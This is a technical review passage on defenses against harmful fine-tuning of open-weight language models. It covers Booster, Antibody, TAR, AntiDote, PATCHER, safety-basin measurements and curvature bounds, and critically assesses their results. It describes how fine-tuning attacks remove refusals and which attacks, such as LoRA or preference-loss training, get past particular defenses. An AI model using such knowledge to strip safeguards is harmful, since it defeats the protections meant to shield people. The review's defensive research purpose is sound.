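*Antibody* arrives at nearly the same penalty from the idea of a flat minimum. It defines the sharpness of the harmful loss as the furthest that loss can fall within a radius $\rho$:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta)=L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho}L_{\text{harm}}(\phi).$$

SAM is designed to keep a loss low, so it measures how far that loss can rise. Here the harmful loss should stay high, so the concern is how far it can fall. The algorithm approximates the minimum with one normalized gradient step, which reduces $L_{\text{sharp}}$ to the bracketed term in Booster's objective.

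The new part is the weight on the penalty. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $s$ the gradient of the sharpness. *Antibody* looks for the update direction closest to $g_{\text{safe}}$ that still reduces sharpness at some minimum rate $a$. The solution is $g_{\text{safe}}+\lambda_t s$, where

$$\lambda_t=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{a-s\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|s\|^2}\right\}.$$

If the safety gradient already reduces sharpness fast enough, $\lambda_t$ is zero and the model takes an ordinary safety step. Otherwise the update includes just enough of $s$ to reach the required rate. Holding $\lambda_t$ constant instead gives Booster. For example, let $g_{\text{safe}}=(1,0)$ and $a=0.2$. With $s=(1,1)$, the product $s\cdot g_{\text{safe}}=1$ exceeds 0.2, so $\lambda_t=0$. With $s=(-1,1)$, the product is $-1$, so the safety step alone would make the harmful loss sharper. In that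 case $\lambda_t=0.6$ and the direction becomes $(0.4,0.6)$, which reduces sharpness at exactly the rate 0.2.

*Antibody* adds two more components. The first trains the model to give a generic refusal at the weights reached after a simulated harmful step, so that the safety loss stays low as well as the harmful loss staying flat. The second, used during the user's fine-tuning, compares the probability the model assigns to each example's answer with the probability it assigns to a generic refusal, and gives less weight to examples for which the refusal is relatively likely.

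An ablation on Llama-2-7B, with 20% harmful data in GSM8K, added the components one at a time. The harmful score was 23.9 with ordinary training, 13.0 with the sharpness penalty, 4.4 after adding the reweighting of user examples, and 1.2 with all three components. The sharpness penalty alone did worse than Booster, which scored 9.1 in the same setting, so choosing $\lambda_t$ at each step does not look like an improvement over a well-chosen constant. Most of the remaining gain came from the reweighting, which someone who downloads the model can leave out.

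### A run of harmful steps

A single step tests the loss only close to the starting weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning. Its method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), is mainly for making unlearning last, though the paper also applies it to refusals.

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard trains the hidden states of hazardous text toward random vectors, much as RMU does. Training then runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the model goes through a simulated attack, which produces a displacement $\delta$. In the outer loop, TAR evaluates a tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked weights and applies the resulting gradient to the original ones:

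$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big[\lambda_{\text{TR}}\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big].$$

This treats $\delta$ as fixed, although the attack depends on the starting point. Accounting for that dependence exactly would require differentiating through all 64 steps. The retain loss, which protects general ability, combines the ordinary training loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing that text's hidden states.

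Setting $L_{\text{TR}}$ to the negative of the attacker's own loss, the obvious choice, works badly. The model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss then quickly fell again. Huang and colleagues tried a one-step version of this objective while developing Booster, and their model collapsed into repeating a single word. Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximize the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack. Entropy has a maximum, reached when the model assigns every next token equal probability, so it cannot explode. With this loss, the attacker's progress stalled throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a preference loss (DPO) that rewards the attacked model for rating a refusal above a harmful answer.

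To save computation, TAR takes several intermediate points from each simulated attack, for example every fourth step, and treats each as a shorter attack. Simulating more steps gave more protection. As the number rose from 8 to 64, the loss during a 1,000-step attack tended to stay on a plateau longer before dropping.

The original results on hazardous knowledge were strong. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000, on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Average accuracy on the biology questions after the attacks was 31.3% with TAR and 57.7% with RMU, compared with 70.5% for the original model and 25% for guessing. TAR also lowered the general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.9%. Giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight kept that score at 62.5%, but the biology score after the attacks rose to 40.8%. TAR improved refusals modestly, with an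 average attack success rate of 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model.

One result suggests that TAR protects against particular kinds of attack more than against how far fine-tuning moves the weights. An attack that trains on harmless text before switching to biology restored accuracy to 63.9% when the simulations did not include it. When they did, accuracy stayed at 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but it also means that undiscovered weaknesses remain.

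Second, TAR failed against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. A model that resisted every weight change up to some distance would have resisted these constrained changes too.

### A trained attacker

Simulating 64 training steps for every update of the defended model takes a lot of compute. *AntiDote* replaces the simulated training run with a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights for the first. The hypernetwork takes the hidden states at a chosen layer as input while the model processes a harmful prompt, and outputs the two thin matrices of a LoRA change to that layer.

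The two networks train alternately. First the hypernetwork learns to generate changes that make the model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed while the model learns to prefer the safe answer with the harmful change in place. A separate loss, computed without the harmful change, preserves general ability, so that what the model learns about ordinary tasks does not depend on the change being present. Generating a change takes one forward pass of a small network, and the whole process is differentiable, which avoids TAR's approximation.

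AntiDote's hypernetwork takes the prompt's hidden states as input, so it can generate a different weight change for each prompt. In this respect AntiDote is closer to activation-space training than to a real attack, in which all prompts share one weight change. The generated changes also may not resemble those that thousands of training steps produce.

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They report up to 27.4% more robustness than competing defenses, with less than 0.5% lost on general benchmarks. Their 52 attacks include jailbreak prompts and manipulated hidden states as well as changes to the weights, so the 27.4% figure does not measure resistance to fine-tuning alone.

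### One long attack, used many times

PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, keeps the long simulated attack and cuts its cost by reusing it. One round works as follows:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune every weight of the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the attacked ones and store the displacement $\delta$.
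3. Train the original model for 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful prompts, using the loss
$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$
with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\delta$ unchanged throughout.

The first term trains the model to stay safe with the stored attack added to its weights, and the second trains it to be safe without the attack. After 15 rounds, the model has had 15,000 safety updates and the simulated attacker has taken 4,500 steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would have taken 4.5 million steps.

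PATCHER perturbs the weights by however far 300 steps of training move them, with no fixed radius. This is far beyond the radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used for SAM. The same perturbation applies to all prompts, as in a real attack.

The defense appears to carry over from one stored attack to the next. Although each round draws new harmful examples, the safety loss rose more slowly under each successive simulated attack, and eventually more slowly than in a model with ordinary safety training. The harmful loss also stayed higher during these attacks, even though PATCHER never trains on it directly.

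Across the methods, the protected loss, the simulated change and its length compare as follows.

| Method | What should stay put | Under which weight change | Over what distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Harmful loss should not fall | One step down the harmful gradient | Fixed, 0.1 by default |
| *Antibody* | Harmful loss should not fall, and refusals should stay likely | One step down the harmful gradient | Fixed radius |
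| TAR | Predictions should stay uncertain, or refusals preferred | Simulated attacks of varied kinds | As far as 64 steps go |
| AntiDote | Safe answers should stay preferred | Low-rank change generated for each prompt | No preset length |
| PATCHER | Safety loss should not rise | Stored displacement from one attack | As far as 300 steps go |

### Two bounds on the gradient error

PATCHER takes two shortcuts, and the paper proves a bound on the error from each. Ideally, training would follow the true gradient, which describes how the safety loss after a real attack changes with the starting weights. PATCHER instead uses the gradient at the attacked weights, as TAR does. The relative error is the length of the difference between the two gradients, divided by the length of the true one. If it is below 1, a small enough training step with the substitute gradient still lowers the safety loss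 after the attack.

The first proposition, on the length of the simulated attack, bounds the error by a sum of two parts, ignoring smaller terms. One part comes from treating the displacement as fixed and grows with the learning rate, the curvature of the harmful loss and the number of steps in the real attack. Simulating more steps does not reduce it. The other part is proportional to how many more steps the real attack takes than the simulated one, so making the simulation as long as the real attack eliminates it.

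The second proposition assumes that the two attacks have equal length and describes the error from reusing a stored displacement after it goes out of date. After $k$ safety updates, reuse adds an error proportional to $k$, to the number of attack steps, and to the square of the learning rate, which is very small. Relative to the error from treating the displacement as fixed, this extra error is about the learning rate times $k$ times the largest curvature of the safety loss. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and $k=1{,}000$, the extra error is a tenth as large as the error from treating the displacement as fixed if the curvature is 10, and equally large if the curvature is 100. The proposition therefore supports reusing the displacement for some number of updates but doesn't specify how many.

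Both results assume an attacker who runs plain gradient descent with the same harmful data and learning rate as the simulation. They also bound the error in a gradient, but a small gradient error does not guarantee that training produces a safe model.

### What the ablations found

The ablations used Qwen2.5-1.5B and a real attack of 2,000 steps on data that was 20% harmful. PATCHER gave little protection with only 50 simulated steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps, with diminishing gains after that.

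The paper presents this as consistent with the first proposition, but the match is only approximate. Against a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces the mismatch by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700, and the bound would keep improving up to 2,000 simulated steps. The paper suggests that the gains level off because the real and simulated attacks use different data and diverge. The amount of harmful data may be a simpler explanation. With four examples per batch, 300 purely harmful steps use 1,200 harmful examples, while the real attack uses about 1,600. A 300-step simulation may therefore already do roughly as much harmful training as the real attack.

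Reusing the displacement had a visible price. The attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests were:

| Updates per stored attack | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Increasing the number of updates from 200 to 500 made little difference, but increasing it to 1,000, the default in the main experiments, raised the rate on every set. The default therefore seems to be above the range in which reuse has little effect on the rate.

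Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, which puts more weight on the attacked model, steadily lowered the attack success rate, but at $\alpha=1$ the model sometimes produced incoherent text. The training curves may explain why. At $\alpha=0.5$, the safety loss was almost the same with and without the stored attack. At higher values, it was lower with the attack, which means that training had begun to favor the attacked weights over the ones the developer would release.

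PATCHER's protection, like TAR's, depends on which attacks it simulates. Its simulated attacker always trains the model to imitate harmful answers, using one optimizer and one learning rate. When an attacker instead used a preference loss, which trains the model to rate harmful answers above its own refusals, safe answers became markedly less likely after about 500 steps. The paper concludes that the two losses push the weights in different directions and suggests simulating several kinds of attacker, though this would make PATCHER less efficient.

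### What the simulations cost

The developers of PATCHER timed five ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B for safety:

| Method | Training time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on safe answers | 1.00 hour | 35.0 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.33 hours | 35.5 GB |
| Booster | 3.32 hours | 54.3 GB |
| TAR | 2.50 hours | 70.6 GB |
| PATCHER | 2.25 hours | 44.1 GB |

Booster is the slowest here even though it simulates only one step, because it has to repeat that step at every update. TAR's time is not directly comparable with the others because it covers only 250 updates of the defended model, while the other methods made 15,000 each. Those 250 updates require at least 16,000 simulated steps. TAR needs considerable computing power on a larger model. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte A100 processors to apply it to Llama-3-8B.

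PATCHER can also run its attacker and defender at the same time on separate processors, with the defender using a displacement from a slightly older copy of the model. This cut the time to 1.55 hours but raised total memory to 91.0 gigabytes, and protection was similar in most tests. These requirements are manageable for a developer that trains a model once, though Vaccine, which perturbs hidden states, still uses the fewest computing resources of the four defenses.

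Ordinary users may also be affected, because a model whose outputs barely react to weight changes could be slow to learn a harmless task, especially through the small changes that LoRA allows. After LoRA training at rank 32 on the mixture of math problems and harmful examples, accuracy on the math problems was 8.0% for Booster, 16.6% for PATCHER and 29.1% for Vaccine. The paper attributes the low scores to insensitive weights. That may be right for Booster, although in Huang and colleagues' experiments Booster models learned the same task slightly better than ordinary ones. For PATCHER this explanation is doubtful, since the model with plain safety training reached only 16.0%.

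## How far the weights can move before safety fails

Weight-space defenses try to keep the safety loss low after the weights have moved. For a small displacement $D$, that loss changes by approximately

$$g\cdot D+\tfrac12 D^{\top}HD,$$

where $g$ and $H$ are now the gradient and Hessian of the safety loss at the released weights. Safety training brings $g$ close to zero, at least on the prompts it covers, which leaves the second term. If $\lambda$ is the largest curvature in any direction, the loss rises by at most $\tfrac12\lambda\|D\|^2$.

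Suppose the model stops refusing once its safety loss has risen by $\tau$. On this estimate it stays safe for every displacement shorter than

$$r=\sqrt{2\tau/\lambda}.$$

With $\tau=0.5$, this distance is 0.1 if $\lambda=100$ and 1 if $\lambda=1$. A flatter minimum increases the distance, but because of the square root, a hundredfold drop in curvature increases it only tenfold. Guo and colleagues measured a drop of about that size after extra safety training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised the attack success rate of their most heavily trained Llama model to 59.6%.

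A random displacement usually does much less damage than the worst one of the same length, because its effect depends on the average curvature instead of the largest. If a model with 7.6 billion weights had a curvature of 10 in 100 directions and zero in the rest, its average curvature would be about $1.3\times10^{-7}$. A random displacement would then have to be about 8,700 times as long as one along any of those 100 directions to raise the loss by the same amount.

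Training on perturbed hidden states can lower the same curvature indirectly. In a single linear layer with input $x$, a weight change $D$ shifts the output by $Dx$, so a curvature of $c$ with respect to the output becomes a curvature of up to $c\|x\|^2$ with respect to the weights. If $c=2$ and $\|x\|=5$, this upper limit is 50, and halving $c$ halves it. The estimate therefore predicts some benefit from both kinds of defense, although perturbing one layer's hidden states does not flatten the loss with respect to the weights of later layers.

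### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters respond to random weight changes. They moved the weights in a random direction, scaled so that a distance of 0.1 changed each layer's weights by 10% of their norm. At each distance they gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for refusal phrases. Each model stayed about as safe as before near its original weights, but farther out the attack success rate rose almost in a single step. They introduced the term "safety basin" for the region where the model stays safe.

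They summarize the result in a score called VISAGE. If $S(\alpha)$ is the attack success rate in percent at distance $\alpha$, the score is

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}\big[100-S(\alpha)\;\big|\;S(\alpha)<100\big],$$

with $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A higher score is meant to indicate that the model will be safer after fine-tuning.

The condition in this formula excludes every point where safety has failed completely, so a model that refuses everything within a distance of 0.05 and nothing beyond it scores 100, the same as one that refuses everything up to 0.4. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats a higher score as a sign of a larger basin, but Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

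The evidence that VISAGE predicts resistance to fine-tuning is thin. It comes from two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat with a score of 85.3 and Vicuna-7B with 73.3. After full-parameter fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score had the lower rate both times, as predicted, but neither model was safe. The score also depends on the system prompt. An early version of Mistral-7B scored 74.1 with its default prompt and 20.8 without one, with the same weights.

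Peng and colleagues also plotted the path of harmful fine-tuning and found that it left the basin, while fine-tuning on a mixture of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples kept Llama-2 inside. The basin is useful for picturing these results but does little to explain them, because a model counts as inside it only if it is still safe.

### Wide basins, cliffs and the directions between

Chen and colleagues repeated the random test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, adding Gaussian noise to every weight and measuring general knowledge, math and coding as well as safety. Qwen's safety score stayed at its maximum up to a noise scale of 0.001. Its coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.80 at a scale of 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models also had wider basins. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hardly had one, and the 32-billion version's basin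 was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

They infer that larger models resist fine-tuning better. The attacks in *TamperBench* do not support this, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ended up more harmful than the 8-billion-parameter one. A wider basin under random noise does not seem to make a model more resistant to attack.

The two teams disagree about whether the basin shape is unique to safety. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, ability in other subjects was best at the original weights and declined gradually as the weights moved away. Chen and colleagues found flat-bottomed basins for every ability when they counted correct answers, but a smooth slope when they measured the likelihood the model gave the correct answer. They attribute the disagreement to this difference in measurement.

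The sharp edge may therefore come partly from how attack success is counted. The probability of a refusal can fall steadily for some distance, but the attack success rate changes only when a different answer becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues think the counting doesn't fully explain the edge, because noisy copies of Qwen refused a request about hacking in noticeably different words. That example suggests that refusal survives real changes in the output, though it covers only one prompt.

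They used gradient steps to search for the most damaging displacement of the same length as the random ones. All the abilities collapsed at the shortest distance they plotted. This shows that there is a cliff somewhere closer than that point, but not exactly where.

Fine-tuning directions came out between these extremes. For each of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, they took the displacement from the original model, stretched it to the length of the random perturbations and moved along it:

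- In the direction of Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official fine-tuned version, the landscape looked much like the random one.
- One pass through Alpaca gave a narrower and sharper basin.
- Ten steps on harmful examples from AdvBench gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly, while math, coding and general knowledge held up.

The harmful direction was therefore close to the worst case for safety but not for general ability, which suits an attacker who wants a capable model. Data without any harmful requests can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues computed one gradient from code with hidden security flaws and another from sound code. The safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from the flawed code, while general knowledge was equally stable along both.

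The actual lengths of these displacements show how little distance means without direction.

| Compared with Qwen2.5-7B | Length of displacement |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a separately pre-trained model | 1,820.83 |
| Random noise of scale 0.003 | 250.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152.06 |
| Alpaca, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, learning rate $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.25 |
| AdvBench, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 0.071 |

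The official update moved the weights about 2,100 times as far as the harmful run did. Chen and colleagues note that common fine-tuning runs all stay within the basin, meaning that they move the weights less than the random noise the model tolerates. Staying within the basin is little evidence that a run is safe, since the harmful run moved the weights the least. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in hidden states, which harmless training moved farther than harmful training did.

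### Narrow in harmful directions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared directions more exactly. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version and called the result the alignment direction. They then measured how far they could move a model's weights along this direction, or along one obtained from harmful fine-tuning, before the model became unsafe.

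| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

These distances are relative, so they can't be compared directly with the lengths in the previous table. The ratios are convincing evidence that a basin that looks wide in one direction can be very narrow in another.

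Yang and colleagues' account of which directions are harmful is less convincing. They found that harmful updates were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, and they take this as a sign that perpendicular movement destroys safety. But their random directions were also almost perpendicular to it, with a similarity of about 0.008, and the basin experiments show that random movement is mostly safe.

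AsFT still turns the idea into a useful defense by penalizing the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction during the user's fine-tuning. This lowered the harmful score from 35.5 to 6.9, averaged over four tasks with Llama-2. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not help. Like *Safety Anchor*, AsFT works only where the defender controls the user's fine-tuning.

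The kind of training matters as well as the data. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the safe region around a model before and after two kinds of attack. Harmful supervised training shrank the region, and reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers nearly eliminated it. The evidence is a single two-dimensional plot, which shows how much of the safe region remained after each attack but not how far the attack had moved the weights. If the pattern is general, a defense that simulates only supervised attacks prepares the model for the milder attack.

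### A guarantee from random noise

A wide basin under random noise does imply a guarantee against every fine-tuning run, including the worst one. The guarantee has the same form as the earlier bound for token substitutions. If $p$ is again the average safety score under weight noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and fine-tuning moves the weights by $D$, the average score under the same noise is at least

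$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|D\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

Chen and colleagues take this result from randomized smoothing, a technique for certifying classifiers against altered inputs, and apply it to weights.

The bound holds because it covers the worst case. The noisy copies of the model form a cloud around the original weights, and a share $p$ of them are safe. Fine-tuning shifts the whole cloud by $D$, which does the most harm if a flat boundary perpendicular to $D$ separates the safe weights from the unsafe ones. With $p=0.9$, that boundary lies $1.28\sigma$ from the center of the cloud, so a shift of $1.28\sigma$ toward it brings the center to the boundary and makes half of the copies unsafe.

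For Qwen2.5-7B, with $\sigma=0.003$ and $p$ at least 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a displacement of about 0.004, the same limit as for token substitutions. Even moving each of the model's 7.6 billion weights by only one millionth gives a displacement of about 0.09, more than 20 times as large. The harmful run in the table has a displacement of 0.071, about 24 times $\sigma$, and its guaranteed score is practically zero.

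Surviving noise at this scale guarantees little, even though the noise has a length of about 251, because it spreads over billions of directions and moves the weights by only about 0.003 in any one of them. An attacker's displacement lies along a single direction, and tests with such noise show little about what happens farther out along it.

More testing would not increase the radius much. Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples to estimate $p$. Even if all of them had been safe, the same statistical test would put $p$ above 0.9999, and the radius would be only about 0.012. To reach a radius of 0.071 with $p=0.9$, the model would have to tolerate noise with a scale of about 0.055. Such noise has a length of roughly 4,600, more than twice the distance between Qwen2.5-7B and the separately pre-trained math model.

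The paper also gives two different noise scales for what appears to be the same test, 0.003 in the worked example and 0.03 in the appendix. Even the larger value would give a radius of only 0.038, about half the length of the harmful run.

Another weakness is that the guarantee covers the average over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, not the fine-tuned model itself, and more noise would not fix this. A company could in principle add noise to the weights before each answer, but someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to. The bound is correct, but it offers no practical protection against the attacks in this report.

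### Training with random noise

Chen and colleagues also tried to widen the basin directly. Their training method adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at every step, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the original ones:

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[\log\pi_{\theta+\epsilon}(x)\big],$$

where $x$ is ordinary training text. This is the simplest form of weight-space perturbation, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass per step, half as many as SAM.

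They pre-trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters in this way, with $\sigma=0.01$, and compared it with models trained with SAM or an ordinary optimizer. They then fine-tuned each model on other data and tracked its loss on the kind of text it was pre-trained on as the weights moved. In the table, distance is the root-mean-square change per weight. The SAM figures are for a radius of 1.0, the better of the two radii they tried.

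| Change to the weights | Distance | Ordinary | SAM | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuning on web text (C4) | 0.0001 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 3.37 |
| Fine-tuning on web text (C4) | 0.00035 | 8.53 | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Fine-tuning on math | 0.0001 | 4.27 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Fine-tuning on math | 0.00035 | 7.64 | 5.88 | 4.57 |
| Fine-tuning on code | 0.0001 | 5.04 | 3.21 | 3.30 |
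| Fine-tuning on code | 0.00035 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.18 |
| Random noise | 0.035 | 7.41 | 5.01 | 3.52 |

Gaussian noise and SAM both reduced forgetting considerably. Chen and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise works best, which is true for long displacements, but SAM was slightly better for short ones on all three datasets. This fits how the methods work, since SAM searches for the worst direction within a small radius, while random noise covers a wider region less thoroughly. A larger SAM radius might have narrowed the gap at long distances, because the larger of the two radii tested was much better than the smaller.

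The last row contradicts Chen and colleagues' proposal that harmless fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise that moves the weights equally far. They reason that fine-tuning is meant to improve the model, so it should be less harmful than blind noise. But fine-tuning the ordinary model on web text raised its loss to 8.53, while noise that moved the weights 100 times as far raised it only to 7.41. Noise tolerance may still be a useful indicator of how much a model will forget, since models that tolerated more noise forgot less overall.

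These tests measured how well a small model predicts text and did not involve refusals or harmful fine-tuning. The paper also reports that the noise-trained model learned the Alpaca task almost as fast as the ordinary one, so the wider basin did not make new behavior harder to learn. That helps most users, but it also helps an attacker who wants to teach the model harmful behavior. Fan and colleagues tested the same kind of noise against relearning and found it much less effective than SAM when the attack made several passes over the data.

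### How harmless fine-tuning can bend toward safety-critical weights

Fine-tuning on a harmless task often weakens refusals, even though such a task should rarely move the weights along safety-critical directions if there are only a few of them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* by suggesting that fine-tuning may start out perpendicular to those directions and then curve toward them.

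Let $u$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and $K$ the Hessian of that loss. If the training steps are very small, the displacement after time $t$ (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps) is

$$D(t)=-t\,u+\tfrac{t^2}{2}Ku+O(t^3).$$

The first term is movement in a straight line. The second describes how the path bends because the gradient changes along the way. The explanation depends on three conditions:

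1. Nearly all of the curvature of the safety loss lies in a few directions.
2. The initial gradient $u$ is almost perpendicular to these directions.
3. The bending term $Ku$ has a substantial component along them.

Suppose a model has two weights and only the second affects safety, with the safety loss having a curvature of 10 in that weight. Let $u=(1,0)$ and $Ku=(0,2)$. The first step doesn't change the second weight, but after time $t$ the displacement is about $(-t,\,t^2)$. At $t=0.1$, the second weight has moved by 0.01 and the safety loss has risen by $\tfrac12\times10\times0.01^2=0.0005$. At $t=0.2$, the weight has moved by 0.04 and the loss has risen by 0.008. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the rise in safety loss by $2^4=16$.

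This fourth-power growth would explain why refusals can seem stable at first and then fail suddenly. It would also limit how much a flat minimum helps. In the example, reducing the curvature of the safety loss a hundredfold lets training run only about 3.2 times as long (the fourth root of 100) before it does the same damage. Removing the safety-critical part of the gradient once, at the start, would not help, because that part is almost zero then and grows later.

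Springer and colleagues prove the bending itself. Under the three conditions, and for short enough times, movement along the safety-critical directions, weighted by their curvature, is at least

$$\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2-a\varepsilon t-bt^3,$$

where $\gamma$ measures the strength of the third condition, $\varepsilon$ is how far the initial gradient is from perpendicular, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $\varepsilon$ is not zero, the middle term is the larger one at the very beginning, so the bound becomes informative only after some training.

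The step from this movement to the fourth-power law has a gap. The proof squares the movement, which gives a term in $t^4$, and then subtracts the error of the quadratic estimate, which can be of order $t^3$. When $t$ is small, this error can be larger than the $t^4$ term. For example, at $t=0.1$, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. The lower bound can then be negative, and therefore uninformative, at the short times when the expansion is most accurate. The law holds when the safety loss is exactly quadratic and the initial gradient is exactly perpendicular, as in the two-weight example, but for real models it is a plausible hypothesis.

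The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues checked the first condition by estimating the Fisher matrix, their measure of curvature, from 100 safe answers. Its eigenvalues fell off steeply in every part of the network they examined, which fits the condition. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so if each answer contributed one gradient, some of that drop was guaranteed.

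They also computed an overlap score, $D^{\top}FD$, where $F$ is the estimated Fisher matrix and $D$ is the change in the weights from fine-tuning. This is twice the quadratic estimate of the damage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Full-parameter fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
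|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

With full-parameter fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the openly harmful examples and the bad financial and medical advice, and much lower for the harmless datasets. It did not identify the chosen Alpaca examples. It also seems to miss much of the damage that math problems did to Qwen, whose harmfulness score rose to 3.42, not far below the scores for bad advice. With LoRA, overlap did not clearly track harmfulness. The paper suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights that a Fisher matrix computed beforehand does not capture.

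The paper presents the overlap score as a way to assess a dataset before fine-tuning, but the formula needs the weights that fine-tuning produces. The score can therefore replace a safety test after fine-tuning, but it cannot predict the result from the data alone. It also depends only on where the weights end up, so it cannot show whether they moved in a straight line or along a curve. Springer and colleagues did not measure the third condition, because computing it for models of this size takes too much compute, and they did not test whether the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. Their results support the quadratic estimate for full-parameter fine-tuning but do not test the bending that is meant to explain why harmless tasks cause harm.

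## How fast an attacker can fine-tune

An attacker who has downloaded the weights can move them the same distance in fewer steps by raising the learning rate $\eta$, but training breaks down when $\eta$ is too large for the curvature of the loss.

### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Take a loss with one weight $w$, measured from its best value, and curvature $\lambda$, so that $L=\tfrac12\lambda w^2$. The gradient is $\lambda w$, and one step of gradient descent gives

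$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

The error shrinks only if $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $\eta<2/\lambda$. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous error, and training diverges.

When several weights share one learning rate, the most sharply curved direction limits how large that rate can be. Suppose a loss has curvature 1 in one coordinate and 100 in the other, so the learning rate $\eta$ must stay below 0.02. At $\eta=0.01$, the error in the steep coordinate vanishes in one step, but the error in the shallow one shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall tenfold. With the best constant learning rate, about 0.0198, it still takes about 115 steps. If both curvatures were 1, a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum in a single step.

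If both curvatures were 100, a single step with $\eta=0.01$ would also be enough. The number of steps therefore depends on the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, not on how sharp the loss is overall.

### Which loss should be flat

A flat safety loss helps a model tolerate displacement. For the harmful loss, flatness has two opposite effects. If the curvature is at most $\lambda$ and the attacker uses $\eta=1/\lambda$, one step lowers the harmful loss by at least

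$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{2\lambda},$$

where $g$ is now its gradient. Small gradients slow the attacker, while low curvature permits larger steps and can speed the attacker up.

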